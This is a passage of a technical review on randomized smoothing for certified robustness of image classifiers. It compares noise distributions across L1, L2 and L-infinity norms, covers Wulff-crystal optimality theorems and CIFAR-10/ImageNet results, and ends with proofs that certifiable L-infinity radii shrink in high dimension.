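The level set method is always as tight as the Neyman–Pearson lemma along the direction it tests, but it needs highly symmetric noise and produces a table of radii. The differential method handles more combinations of noise and norm, and often gives a formula for the radius. It is guaranteed to be exact only for infinitesimal shifts, because it lets the attacker choose a new worst region at every step.

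To measure how much smaller the differential radius is, Yang and colleagues computed L2 radii both ways for the density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂√d). The differential radius was very slightly smaller in 2 and 4 dimensions, and the two curves were indistinguishable in 32 and 1,024 dimensions.

For this noise, the fastest-growing region is a cone with its tip at the current input, so it moves with the input. In high dimension, almost all of the noise lies in a thin spherical shell, where a cone and a half-space cut off nearly the same cap. A fixed half-space is therefore close to the fastest-growing region at every step, which is why the gap closes.

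High dimension does not always remove the slack, however. For uniform noise on a cube against L-infinity attacks, the differential method gives a radius of (2λ/d)(ρ − 1/2), while the exact radius of Lee and colleagues approaches (2λ/d) log(1/(3/2 − ρ)) as d grows. At ρ = 0.9 these are 0.40 and 0.51 times 2λ/d, so the differential radius is 22% too small even for very large images. Yang and colleagues' approximation, which treats the two as equal in high dimension, is accurate only when ρ is close to 1/2. The slack arises because the cube moves in every coordinate at once, so some points that enter through the leading face in one coordinate soon leave through the trailing face in another. The differential method does not account for this loss.

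The differential method's main advantage over f-divergences is that it allows the noise and the attack to have different norms. Yang and colleagues point out that the divergence framework had bounds for noise of the form exp(−‖z‖ₚ) only against attacks in the same norm. The differential method also covers Laplace noise against L-infinity attacks. For a shift toward a corner of the L-infinity ball, the slope is a sum of d random signs divided by λ, which is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation √d/λ, so the radius is about λΦ⁻¹(ρ)/√d.

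### Radii by noise and norm

The last column gives the radius in multiples of the noise level σ, for ρ = 0.9 and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

| Noise density | Norm | Certified radius | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | L2 | σΦ⁻¹(ρ) | 1.28 |
| exp(−‖z‖₂/λ) | L2 | λ(d − 1) arctanh(c) | 1.28 |
| Uniform on a ball of radius λ | L2 | 2λy | 1.05 |
| Laplace, exp(−‖z‖₁/λ) | L1 | −λ log(2(1 − ρ)) | 1.14 |
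| Laplace, exp(−‖z‖₁/λ) | L-infinity | about λΦ⁻¹(ρ)/√d | 0.016 |
| exp(−‖z‖∞/λ) | L1 | 2dλ(ρ − 1/2) | 1.38 |
| exp(−‖z‖∞/λ) | L-infinity | −λ log(2(1 − ρ)) | 0.0009 |
| Uniform on a cube from −λ to λ | L1 | 2λ(ρ − 1/2) | 1.39 |
| Uniform on a cube from −λ to λ | L-infinity | 2λ(1 − (3/2 − ρ)^(1/d)) | 0.0006 |

In the second row, c is the value that one coordinate of a random unit vector exceeds with probability 1 − ρ. In the third row, y is the value for which one coordinate of a random point in the unit ball lies between −y and y with probability ρ − 1/2.

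For the three spherical noises, the L1 radius equals the L2 radius, because a perturbation of a given L1 norm has the largest L2 norm when it changes a single coordinate. Dividing this radius by √d gives the L-infinity radius, which is 0.023σ for the Gaussian.

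## 2020: the best noise shape for a given norm

In the table above, uniform noise on a cube certifies the largest L1 radius and Gaussian noise certifies the largest L-infinity radius. Neither noise has the same shape as the set of attacks it protects against, since the L1 ball is a diamond and the L-infinity ball is a cube. Yang and colleagues explained this pattern by using a result about the shapes of crystals to prove which shape of noise makes the other classes gain votes most slowly when the vote is close.

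### Shadows

Suppose the noise is uniform on a convex region S of volume 1. As with the cube, the worst base classifier gives the other classes all the volume that the shift newly reaches, so

G(p, v) = p + Vol((S + v) \ S),

where (S + v) \ S is the part of the shifted region that lies outside the original, and G cannot exceed 1.

To find this volume, cut S into thin rods parallel to v. The shift pushes each rod forward and adds a piece of length ‖v‖₂ at its front end. The cross-sections of the rods together make up the shadow that S would cast if light shone along v. For a small shift, the attacker therefore gains

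‖v‖₂ × (area of the shadow of S along v).

For larger shifts this is an upper limit, because a rod shorter than the shift adds only its own length.

The depth of S along v doesn't appear in the formula. A long, thin region resists an attack along its length well, but the attacker can attack across its width instead. The best S has the smallest gain under the worst shift of norm 1. That worst gain is the growth rate Γ from the differential method. For uniform noise it is the same at every p, so the certified radius is at least (ρ − 1/2)/Γ.

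### Three regions in the plane

With only two coordinates, the gains are easy to work out by hand. The table gives the worst gain per unit of attack for three regions of area 1.

| Region | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Disc | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Diamond | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The disc has diameter 1.13, so its shadow is 1.13 wide in every direction. An L-infinity attacker can shift both coordinates by 1, which gives an L2 length of 1.41 and a gain of 1.60. The diamond is a unit square standing on one corner, so it is 1.41 tall, and a shift of 1 along an axis gains 1.41. A shift of (1, 1) has length 1.41 but is perpendicular to one of the diamond's sides, and the shadow in that direction is only 1 wide, so the gain is also 1.41.

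No convex region does better than the square against L1 attacks. A region of area 1 fits in a box of the same width and height, so its width times its height is at least 1, and one of the two must be at least 1. A small horizontal shift gains area at a rate equal to the height, and a small vertical shift at a rate equal to the width, so the attacker can always get a rate of at least 1.

At ρ = 0.9, these gains guarantee L1 radii of 0.40 for the square, 0.35 for the disc and 0.28 for the diamond.

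Shaping the noise like the attack ball gives the worst of the three regions against both L1 and L-infinity, although it seems like the natural choice. An L1 attacker moves farthest in L2 distance by changing only one coordinate, and the diamond has its largest shadow in that direction. The square has its largest shadow along its diagonals, where a perturbation of L1 size 1 has an L2 length of only 0.71. A good region has small shadows in the directions where the attacker can move far, and can have large ones elsewhere.

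### Wulff's crystal

In 1901 the Russian crystallographer George Wulff studied the shape that a crystal of fixed volume takes when it minimises its surface energy. The energy per unit of area depends on which way a face points. Wulff's rule is to draw a plane facing each direction, at a distance from the centre proportional to the energy per unit of area of a face pointing that way. The crystal is the part of space inside all the planes. Wulff stated the rule without proof, and mathematicians proved it in full generality much later.

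The noise problem has the same form because the attacker gains volume through the surface of S. A patch of surface with area A and outward unit normal n sweeps out a volume of A(n·v) if it faces forwards, and adds nothing otherwise. The equivalent of surface energy is the average exposure of a patch to the attacker's extreme moves. Yang and colleagues define it as

c(n) = the average of |n·y| over the corners y of the attack ball.

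The Wulff crystal for that attack is the set of points z with n·z ≤ c(n) for every unit vector n.

In the plane, the L1 ball has corners (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). A face perpendicular to an axis has c = 0.5, and a diagonal face has c = 0.71. The four planes perpendicular to the axes, each 0.5 from the centre, form a square whose corners lie 0.71 from the centre, so the diagonal planes only touch those corners. For L-infinity, the corners are (±1, ±1), and c is 1 for faces perpendicular to an axis and 0.71 for diagonal ones. The diagonal planes form a diamond, and the planes perpendicular to the axes only touch its tips.

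### Higher dimensions

Against L1, the crystal is a cube in any dimension. Against L2, every direction has the same c, so the crystal is a ball.

In three dimensions, the L-infinity crystal is a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve diamond-shaped faces. This already breaks the pattern in the planar results, which suggest using the dual ball. The dual ball is the cube for L1, the ball for L2 and the diamond (an octahedron in three dimensions) for L-infinity. At volume 1, the worst L-infinity gains are 1.89 for the dodecahedron, 2.09 for the ball, 2.48 for the octahedron and 3 for the cube.

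In general, the L-infinity crystal is a zonotope. It consists of every sum you can get by multiplying each corner of the attack ball by a number between 0 and 1 and adding the results, all rescaled. On CIFAR-10, the attack ball has 2^3072 corners. Yang and colleagues describe the crystal as hard to sample from and use spherical noise instead.

The ball is a good substitute for the crystal, which always lies between two balls whose radii differ by a factor of √2. In high dimension, most of the planes in Wulff's construction are at almost the same distance from the centre. This is because, for a typical unit vector n, the product n·y is a sum of thousands of small terms with random signs, so it is nearly Gaussian and its average absolute value is close to 0.80.

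The worst gains at volume 1 in high dimension are:

| Region | L1 | L-infinity | L-infinity on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1 | d | 3,072 |
| Ball | 1.65 | 1.65√d | 91 |
| L1 ball | 2.72 | 2.17√d | 120 |

Yang and colleagues calculate that the L-infinity crystal approaches 1.65√d, as the ball does. They present this as a heuristic claim rather than a theorem because it relies on an approximation for the determinants of random matrices, which they checked numerically. If it is right, a defender whose images have thousands of pixels loses almost nothing by using a ball instead of the crystal.

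### The theorem for uniform noise

The optimality theorem requires the attack ball to be a polytope that is symmetric about the origin and has interchangeable corners, meaning that for any two corners, some linear map takes one to the other while permuting the whole set of corners. The L1 and L-infinity balls meet these conditions. Among all regions with the same volume, the Wulff crystal then has the smallest worst gain for an infinitesimal shift. The regions it is compared with need not be convex, but they must have a finite surface area.

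The proof has four steps.

1. For any region, the gain under a small shift v is the integral of max(0, n·v) over the surface. This is a convex function of v, so the worst allowed shift is a corner of the attack ball.
2. The worst corner gains at least as much as the average corner. Since each corner y has an opposite corner −y, the average gain is half the integral of c(n) over the surface.
3. This integral is a surface energy, so by Wulff's theorem the crystal minimises it.
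4. The crystal inherits the symmetry of the corners, so every corner gains the same amount against it. Its worst gain equals its average gain, which no other region can beat.

The L2 ball has no corners, but the same argument works if we average over the whole sphere instead. Step 3 then becomes the classical isoperimetric theorem that a ball has the least surface for its volume. For a norm such as L3, step 4 fails because some points on the boundary of the attack ball are not equivalent to others. The worst gain could then exceed the average, so the theorem does not identify the best region.

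### Noise that is not uniform

Most noise densities fall off gradually, so Yang and colleagues prove a second theorem to cover them. It compares symmetric densities (q(z) = q(−z)) whose superlevel sets have the same volume at every level but may differ in shape. Among these, the growth rate Γ(1/2) is smallest for the density whose superlevel sets are concentric Wulff crystals. The densities must also have bounded variation, which permits jumps such as the one at the edge of a cube and holds for every density they use. The attack ball must satisfy the same conditions as before.

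The proof treats the density as a stack of uniform layers, one for each superlevel set. When the noise starts to move, each layer gains probability along its leading surface and loses it along its trailing surface. In a symmetric density, the points on leading surfaces hold half of the probability. At p = 1/2, the other classes can therefore occupy all of the leading surfaces and none of the trailing ones, so Γ(1/2) is the sum of the layers' gains. Reshaping every layer into a crystal of the same volume minimises the average gain over the corners, and by symmetry this average again equals the worst case.

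When p is below 1/2, the region assigned to the other classes can cover only part of the leading surfaces. In the worst case, it covers the points where the density falls most steeply relative to its height. Which points these are depends on the spacing of the layers as well as their shape, so the theorem applies only to p = 1/2. This corresponds to inputs with ρ just above 1/2, where the certified radius is approximately (ρ − 1/2)/Γ(1/2).

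### Equal volume and equal noise level

The theorems fix volumes rather than σ, so they don't directly give a fair comparison between noises. In high dimension, uniform noise on a region of volume 1 has σ = 0.29 for the cube, 0.26 for the L1 ball and 0.24 for the L2 ball, so the cube's lower gain comes with more noise.

Uniform noise on a cube is still the best noise against L1 after the correction. If one coordinate of the noise has a density that peaks at zero, the half-space on the positive side of that coordinate has probability 1/2 and gains probability at a rate equal to the height of the peak. If the highest peak is elsewhere, some other region gains at least that fast. A density whose peak has height M has a standard deviation of at least 1/(√12 M), and only uniform noise attains this minimum. Since at least one coordinate has a standard deviation no larger than σ, no symmetric noise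 can have Γ(1/2) below 0.289/σ, which is the value for uniform noise on a cube.

Against L2 perturbations, the correction favours the ball, because a ball has the smallest root mean square length of any region with its volume. Reshaping the superlevel sets into balls lowers both the growth rate and the noise level. Scaling the noise back up to the original σ then lowers the growth rate further.

The remaining choice is the profile, which is how the density falls off from one crystal-shaped level set to the next. Yang and colleagues prove a lower limit on Γ(1/2) for a given spread, and noise approaches the limit when nearly all of it lies close to one level set. High-dimensional Gaussian noise is concentrated in this way. On CIFAR-10, its Γ(1/2) is within about 0.02% of the limit, which leaves almost no room for a better L2 noise when votes are nearly tied. This agrees with the earlier experiments,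 in which singular noise at best matched the Gaussian.

Noise with a good shape can still give a small certified radius if its profile is poor. Yang and colleagues derive a formula for the L1 radius of noise with density proportional to ‖z‖∞^(−j) exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), whose level sets are all cubes. On CIFAR-10, the radius is 3.46σ(ρ − 1/2) when j = 0. When j = 2,972, the noise still lies near the surface of a single cube, and the factor of 3.46 falls only to 3.41. When j = 3,070, the noise spreads over cubes of very different sizes, and the factor falls to 1.41, the same as for Laplace noise when the vote is nearly tied.

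### Clear votes

At equal σ and ρ = 0.6, the L1 radii given earlier follow the order the theory predicts. Uniform noise on a cube gives the largest radius, followed by Gaussian noise and then Laplace noise. The order reverses at ρ = 0.99, which the growth rates at σ = 1 explain.

| Probability p of the other classes | Uniform on a cube | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
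| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.027 | 0.014 |

The theorem minimises the top row. Under uniform noise, the attacker gains newly reached volume at the same rate no matter how few votes the other classes start with. Under Laplace noise, the attacker can only multiply the probability the other classes already have, so a small probability grows very slowly at first.

At equal σ, uniform noise gives the largest L1 radius of the three for ρ up to about 0.93, Gaussian noise between about 0.93 and 0.95, and Laplace noise above that. Uniform noise cannot certify an L1 radius above 1.73σ, so a radius of 4 requires σ of at least 2.3. Laplace noise with σ = 1 can certify the same radius, but only if ρ exceeds 0.998.

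Yang and colleagues observed more generally that fatter tails enlarge the radius at high ρ, as long as the noise stays concentrated near one level set. *UniCR* (2022) found a similar effect in a numerical search over densities proportional to exp(−|z/α|^β) in each coordinate. Laplace noise has β = 1, Gaussian noise has β = 2, and very large β approaches uniform noise. When ρ was close to 1, β = 0.75 gave larger L1 radii than Laplace noise. The search used a small network on MNIST, where votes are nearly always one-sided, and approximated each radius from 1,000 samples, so it is weak evidence about harder datasets. It doesn't conflict with the theorem, which concerns nearly even votes.

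### Noise and the base classifier

Both theorems compare radii at a given ρ. They don't account for how often a network recognises the image under each noise, which can matter more than the geometry. Yang and colleagues measured an advantage for uniform noise and attribute much more of it to training than to larger radii at the same ρ. At equal σ, a fully connected network was equally accurate under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, but convolutional networks were more accurate under uniform noise.

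They then applied a fixed rotation to the noise, which leaves σ unchanged but turns the cube so that its faces no longer line up with the pixel axes. The advantage in accuracy disappeared. When they rotated the images instead, a smaller advantage remained. They concluded that good noise must suit the network and the data as well as the norm.

The theorems also assume that the defender adds noise independent of the image. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* accepts the case for uniform noise under this assumption, then drops the assumption. Its "splitting noise" draws a random threshold between 0 and 2λ for each pixel value. When λ is at least 0.5, a threshold below 1 splits the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals, and the network receives the midpoint of the interval that contains the pixel value. If the threshold is above 1, the network receives 0.5.

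An attack changes what the network receives only if a threshold falls between a pixel's old and new values. For a pixel changed by |vᵢ|, this happens with probability |vᵢ|/(2λ), so the probability that it happens anywhere in the image is at most ‖v‖₁/(2λ). The certified radius is therefore 2λ(ρ − 1/2). Uniform noise with the same λ gives the same radius at the same ρ, so splitting noise does not contradict the geometric result.

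The advantage of splitting noise is that it can make ρ larger. At λ = 1.5, both splitting noise and additive uniform noise destroy a pixel's information with probability 2/3. With additive uniform noise, any noisy value between −0.5 and 1.5 could have come from any pixel value, so the network has to learn to ignore that whole range. With splitting noise, it has to ignore only the value 0.5.

The thresholds also don't need to be independent, because the bound adds up the probabilities for the separate pixels. A single random number can therefore set all of them. Since image files store only 256 brightness levels, the defender can run the network on every possible case and compute ρ exactly. At σ = 3.5, this takes about 3,100 evaluations instead of 100,000 samples. On CIFAR-10, this method certified more images than additive uniform noise at every L1 radius tested, from 0.5 to 4.

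## 2020 onwards: which noise distributions did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The theory compares radii at a given ρ, but certified accuracy also depends on how high ρ is under each noise. Yang and colleagues measured the combined effect by training a separate network for every noise distribution at every noise level, and later papers still compare their results with these.

### The design of the comparison

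The experiments used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Both are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Certification followed the usual sampling procedure, with 64 noisy copies of each image to choose the candidate class and 100,000 to bound ρ.

The reported figure at each radius is the best that each distribution achieved at any noise level σ. All distributions had the same seven values of σ, from 0.15 to 1.5, and those with cube-shaped level sets had eight more, up to 3.5. Uniform noise needs the extra values because its L1 radius cannot exceed 1.73σ, which is 2.6 at σ = 1.5.

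### L1 attacks

Uniform noise on a cube beat Laplace noise, the previous best, at every radius:

| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 31% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 46% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60% | 55% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 24% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
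| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 51% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70% | 60% | 53% | 47% | 39% | 28% |

Stability training teaches the network to classify the clean image and penalises it when its output on a noisy copy differs. It helped most at large radii. On CIFAR-10, pre-training on shrunken ImageNet images raised certified accuracy further, to 74% at radius 0.5 and 33% at radius 4.

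The extra noise levels may exaggerate the lead of uniform noise at large radii. Levine and Feizi (2021) repeated the uniform-noise experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* and came within 1.5 percentage points of the original figures. Without stability training, their best network at radius 1 had σ = 1, which is inside the shared range, so the 20-point lead at that radius doesn't have this problem. From radius 1.5 upwards, their best networks had σ of at least 1.75, and Yang and colleagues did not try Laplace noise at those levels. Laplace noise needs a ρ of 0.99 to certify radius 4 at σ = 1.5. It would need only 0.90 at σ = 3.5, although the images would also be harder to classify.

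Yang and colleagues also tested noise whose density falls off with the largest coordinate, either exponentially or as a power law. After tuning, these distributions with cube-shaped level sets only matched uniform noise. Noise with independent heavy-tailed coordinates and noise with diamond-shaped level sets both did worse. They concluded that the shape of the level sets matters more than the tails.

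### L2 and L-infinity attacks

No noise beat the Gaussian against L2 attacks. Yang and colleagues tried uniform noise on a ball and two families of spherical noise, one with exponential and one with power-law tails. With good settings, these distributions performed about as well as the Gaussian, and noise concentrated at the centre did no better.

Against L-infinity attacks, spherical noise did better than cubic or diamond-shaped noise, as one would expect from the certified radii alone. At ρ = 0.9 on CIFAR-10, uniform noise on a cube gives an L-infinity radius almost 40 times smaller than Gaussian noise does, so a network would have to be far more accurate under uniform noise to make up the difference.

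### How much of the L1 gain comes from training

Part of uniform noise's gain in L1 comes from its certificate. At σ = 1, certifying an L1 radius of 1 requires a ρ of at least 0.79 with uniform noise, 0.84 with Gaussian noise and 0.88 with Laplace noise. An image with ρ = 0.85 under both uniform and Laplace noise is certified at that radius only with uniform noise.

The fully connected network was equally accurate under all three noises, so it gives a rough measure of how much this contributes. With that network, uniform noise still certified more CIFAR-10 images than the other two, but by a much smaller margin than with the Wide ResNet.

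The training advantage of uniform noise also grew with the quality of the convolutional network. AlexNet, an early network, was considerably more accurate under uniform noise than under Gaussian or Laplace noise, and the gap was even larger for the Wide ResNet.

The rotation experiments help explain why convolutional networks benefit. If a rotation mixes all the coordinates, the noise on each pixel becomes a weighted sum of thousands of independent draws, which is nearly Gaussian whatever the original distribution was. The three noises are then almost indistinguishable to the network, which would explain why rotating the noise removed the advantage. Rotating the images instead only reduced the advantage. This keeps the noise on each coordinate uniform, but neighbouring pixels no longer resemble each other.

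One possible reason is that uniform noise is easier to remove from flat parts of an image. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels have the same true value and σ = 1. With Gaussian noise, the best simple estimate of that value is the average of the nine noisy values, which has a typical error of 0.33. With uniform noise, the midpoint between the highest and lowest values has a typical error of 0.23. A filter applied to small patches could learn to exploit this, but only if neighbouring pixels are similar and the noise on each one is uniform.

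*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* unintentionally provides another comparison. It estimates ρ from a linear approximation of the network near the image, rather than by running the network on noisy copies. The estimate depends on the noise only through its covariance, so uniform and Laplace noise with equal σ get the same ρ and differ only in their radius formulas. At L1 radius 1, uniform noise led by 3 percentage points on each dataset, compared with 9 on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10 in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The smaller lead is consistent with training playing a large role, but it is weak evidence because the estimated votes were often very one-sided, which by itself narrows the gap.

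Yang and colleagues found that every network was most accurate on the noise it was trained on, so comparing noise distributions fairly requires retraining the network for each one. Comparisons that reuse networks, such as those in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, therefore tend to favour the noise used in training.

### A conflicting ranking from 2025

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, reached a different conclusion about L1. Their method, UCAN, uses a small network to choose the mean and spread of the noise separately for each pixel of each image. They recommend Laplace noise against L1 attacks and Gaussian noise against L-infinity attacks. The second recommendation agrees with Yang and colleagues. Their L1 results on CIFAR-10 were:

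| L1 radius | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 82% | 77% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 76% | 72% | 66% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 66% | 61% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 56% | 52% |
| 3.5 | 0% | 47% | 50% |
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 46% |

Uniform noise does best up to radius 1.5, although Hong and colleagues describe the Gaussian as best at small and medium radii. Uniform noise then drops to zero because they used a single noise level, σ = 1, and the generator could reduce the noise on individual pixels but not raise it above that level. With 100,000 samples, the largest possible L1 radius at σ = 1 is 1.7 for uniform noise, 3.8 for Gaussian noise and 6.3 for Laplace noise. The zeros in the table are exactly at the radii above these limits.

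Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a larger σ for uniform noise at larger radii. When Levine and Feizi repeated the experiment, the best uniform-noise network at radius 2 had σ = 1.75. Hong and colleagues' ranking therefore shows only which noise to use at large radii if σ must stay at 1, not that Laplace noise is better when the defender can choose σ.

Hong and colleagues report the guaranteed radius and a second measure based on the certified region's volume, which makes comparison harder still. When the noise differs between pixels, the certified region extends further in some directions than in others. Suppose an image has two pixel values and the region extends 2 units along one and 0.5 along the other. The volume measure is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, but an attacker may succeed with a perturbation only slightly longer than 0.5. They acknowledge that the measure is not a guarantee.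 A distribution that allows very uneven noise can score well on it without protecting against the worst direction.

UCAN's accuracies are also far above those of other methods, and a condition in its certificate may explain this. The generator sets the noise based on the clean image, and the proof assumes that an attacked version of the image gets the same noise. A deployed system would receive only the attacked image and set the noise based on that. The certificate doesn't cover this change, so these figures don't belong in a list of the best guarantees for a deployed classifier.

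### The best L1 results now

Splitting noise has replaced additive uniform noise as the leading choice against L1 attacks. The table compares the best results on CIFAR-10, with or without stability training, from Levine and Feizi's experiments:

| L1 radius | Additive uniform noise | Splitting noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 72% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 63% |
| 2.0 | 47% | 51% |
| 3.0 | 39% | 43% |
| 4.0 | 27% | 36% |

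At medium noise levels, most of the gain comes from computing ρ exactly instead of estimating it. At high levels, more of it comes from the clearer images the network receives. Levine and Feizi tried to give additive noise the same benefit by adding a trained denoising layer, but the gap remained. Certification with splitting noise is also faster, taking 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at σ = 3.5, compared with 13.4 seconds for additive noise. On ImageNet, splitting noise did better at all three noise levels they tested.

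In *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, Voracek and Hein (2023) enlarged L1 certificates without changing the classifier or the noise. They used the fact that every pixel value in an attacked image must stay between 0 and 1.

Additive uniform noise shows why this helps. The usual certificate assumes that an attacker with an L1 budget of 4 changes one pixel value by 4, but no value can change by more than 1. The attacker has to spread the change over at least four values, which leaves more overlap between the original and shifted cubes. At σ = 3.5, the overlap rises from 0.67 to (1 − 1/(2λ))⁴ = 0.71, and the ρ needed to certify radius 4 falls from 0.83 to 0.79.

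The highest published L1 figures come from methods whose guarantees are incomplete. Besides UCAN, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 85% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on ImageNet at radius 1 with uniform noise. Its confidence bound covers only the errors from sampling the approximation, not the difference between the approximation and the real network, so the certificate may not hold for the real network.

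### Diffusion denoisers and the best L2 results

The noise used against L2 attacks has not changed since 2019, but the base classifier has. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that the best results at small radii come from putting a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. To use one for smoothing, the defender selects the step whose noise level matches σ, rescales the noisy copy to match that step, and runs the model once. The classifier then receives a fairly clean image, so it does not have to learn to cope with noise.

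This arrangement favours Gaussian noise because standard diffusion models are trained to remove it. A defender who adds Gaussian noise can use a large, ready-made denoiser at many values of σ. The same model isn't trained to remove uniform or Laplace noise, so a defender who adds either would need to train a new denoiser to get the full benefit.

Hong and colleagues list the scores of earlier methods alongside their own. The table compares the 2019 results of Cohen and colleagues with those of *DiffSmooth* (2023), which combines a diffusion denoiser with a second, smaller round of smoothing:

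| L2 radius | CIFAR-10, 2019 | CIFAR-10, *DiffSmooth* | ImageNet, 2019 | ImageNet, *DiffSmooth* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 44% | 37% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 22% | 19% | 31% |

All of these use Gaussian noise, so their gains of 10 to 23 percentage points came from better base classifiers and training. No change in the shape of the noise has produced a comparable L2 gain.

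A stronger classifier can raise certified accuracy further. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reported 71% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, using a diffusion model as the denoiser and a large pre-trained classifier. Hong and colleagues' table lists only 41% for that paper, so it understates the accuracy that denoisers can reach.

The 71% also holds against L1 attacks of the same radius, because the L1 norm of a perturbation is never smaller than its L2 norm. Yang and colleagues reached only 60% with uniform noise at L1 radius 0.5, but the difference comes more from the classifier than from the noise, since their network was much weaker. Still, a defender with a good diffusion model may get a better L1 guarantee from Gaussian noise at small radii, even though uniform noise has the better L1 certificate.

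The newest L2 gains come from choosing σ separately for each image. Dual smoothing first predicts a suitable σ and certifies that an attacker can't change that prediction, then certifies the class as usual. Sun and colleagues use Gaussian noise and a diffusion denoiser for both stages. Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 15.7% at radius 1, and on ImageNet by 8.6% and 17.1% at the same radii. Inference takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

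### The best L-infinity results

The best L-infinity certificates from smoothing are mostly converted from L2 certificates. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) lists certified accuracies of 62.6% at 2/255 and 25.2% at 8/255 as the best known results for smoothing on CIFAR-10, both converted from L2. It describes smoothing as competitive at the smaller radius but not at larger ones.

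Denoisers have improved certified accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 2/255 but not at 8/255. A radius of 2/255 requires an L2 radius of 0.43, so the 66% that *DiffSmooth* certified at L2 radius 0.5 also applies there. A radius of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74, and *DiffSmooth* certified 25% at 1.75, about the same as before denoisers. The mixed-norm noise of 2020 had reached 32% at 8/255, which only matched interval bound propagation.

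Deterministic methods have another advantage here. Some networks have an architecture that limits how fast their outputs can change, so a single evaluation is enough to certify an image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that Gaussian smoothing imposes the same kind of limit by averaging over noise. Smoothing works with any network, but its limit applies to L2 changes, and converting it to L-infinity gives a weaker guarantee as images get larger. On ImageNet, the 40% of images that *DiffSmooth* certified at L2 radius 1.5 are protected against changes of just under one brightness level to every pixel value.

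## 2020–2021: proofs that no noise certifies large L-infinity radii in high dimension

Gaussian noise certifies useful L2 radii on ImageNet, but the L-infinity radii converted from them are tiny, and noise designed for L-infinity attacks has helped only a little. In 2020 three groups concurrently proved that a better noise distribution cannot solve this problem. An L-infinity radius certified from ρ alone must shrink roughly as 1/√d unless the noise grows to compensate. The three proofs make different assumptions, and none covers every case.

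### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Suppose σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.99. Gaussian noise then certifies an L2 radius of 1.16 in any dimension, which converts to an L-infinity radius of 1.16/√d. The formulas of Yang and colleagues give the following L-infinity radii, in brightness levels (multiples of 1/255):

| Noise | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Laplace | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| exp(−‖z‖∞/λ) | 0.3 | 0.006 |
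| Uniform on a cube | 0.1 | 0.002 |

ImageNet images have 49 times as many coordinates as CIFAR-10 images, so the Gaussian and Laplace radii fall by a factor of √49 = 7, and the other two fall by a factor of 49. Researchers usually study L-infinity attacks of 8 or 16 levels, but none of these certificates covers an attack of even one level on ImageNet.

### Independent noise in every coordinate

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved the simplest of the three results in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. For a wide class of noises with independent, identically distributed coordinates, the largest certifiable Lp radius shrinks with the dimension d as d^(1/p − 1/2) when p is above 2, which gives 1/√d for L-infinity.

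One base classifier and one attack that break the guarantee are enough to put an upper limit on a radius. Let S be the sum of the noise coordinates divided by √d. If the coordinates are independent and symmetric about zero, S is also symmetric and has standard deviation σ. Take a base classifier that returns another class whenever S exceeds a threshold t, chosen so that this happens with probability 1 − ρ.

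An attacker who adds r to every pixel value moves S by r√d. Once r√d reaches t, the other class has at least half of the vote, so the certified radius is at most t/√d. Chebyshev's inequality limits how large t can be. At most σ²/t² of the probability lies further than t from zero, and half of that is on each side, so 1 − ρ ≤ σ²/(2t²). Hence

R ≤ σ/√(2(1 − ρ)d).

In the example above, this is 16.3 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on ImageNet, about three times the Gaussian radii.

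Independent noise cannot come close to that limit if the distribution of each coordinate stays fixed as d grows. By the central limit theorem, S is then nearly Gaussian when d is large, so the threshold t is close to σΦ⁻¹(ρ) and the upper limit falls to the Gaussian radius. Such noise therefore cannot beat the Gaussian even by a constant factor. Only noise whose tails get heavier with the dimension could do so.

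The Chebyshev limit also holds for symmetric noise whose coordinates are dependent but uncorrelated. This includes the mixed-norm noise of Zhang and colleagues, so their L-infinity gains cannot include a better rate.

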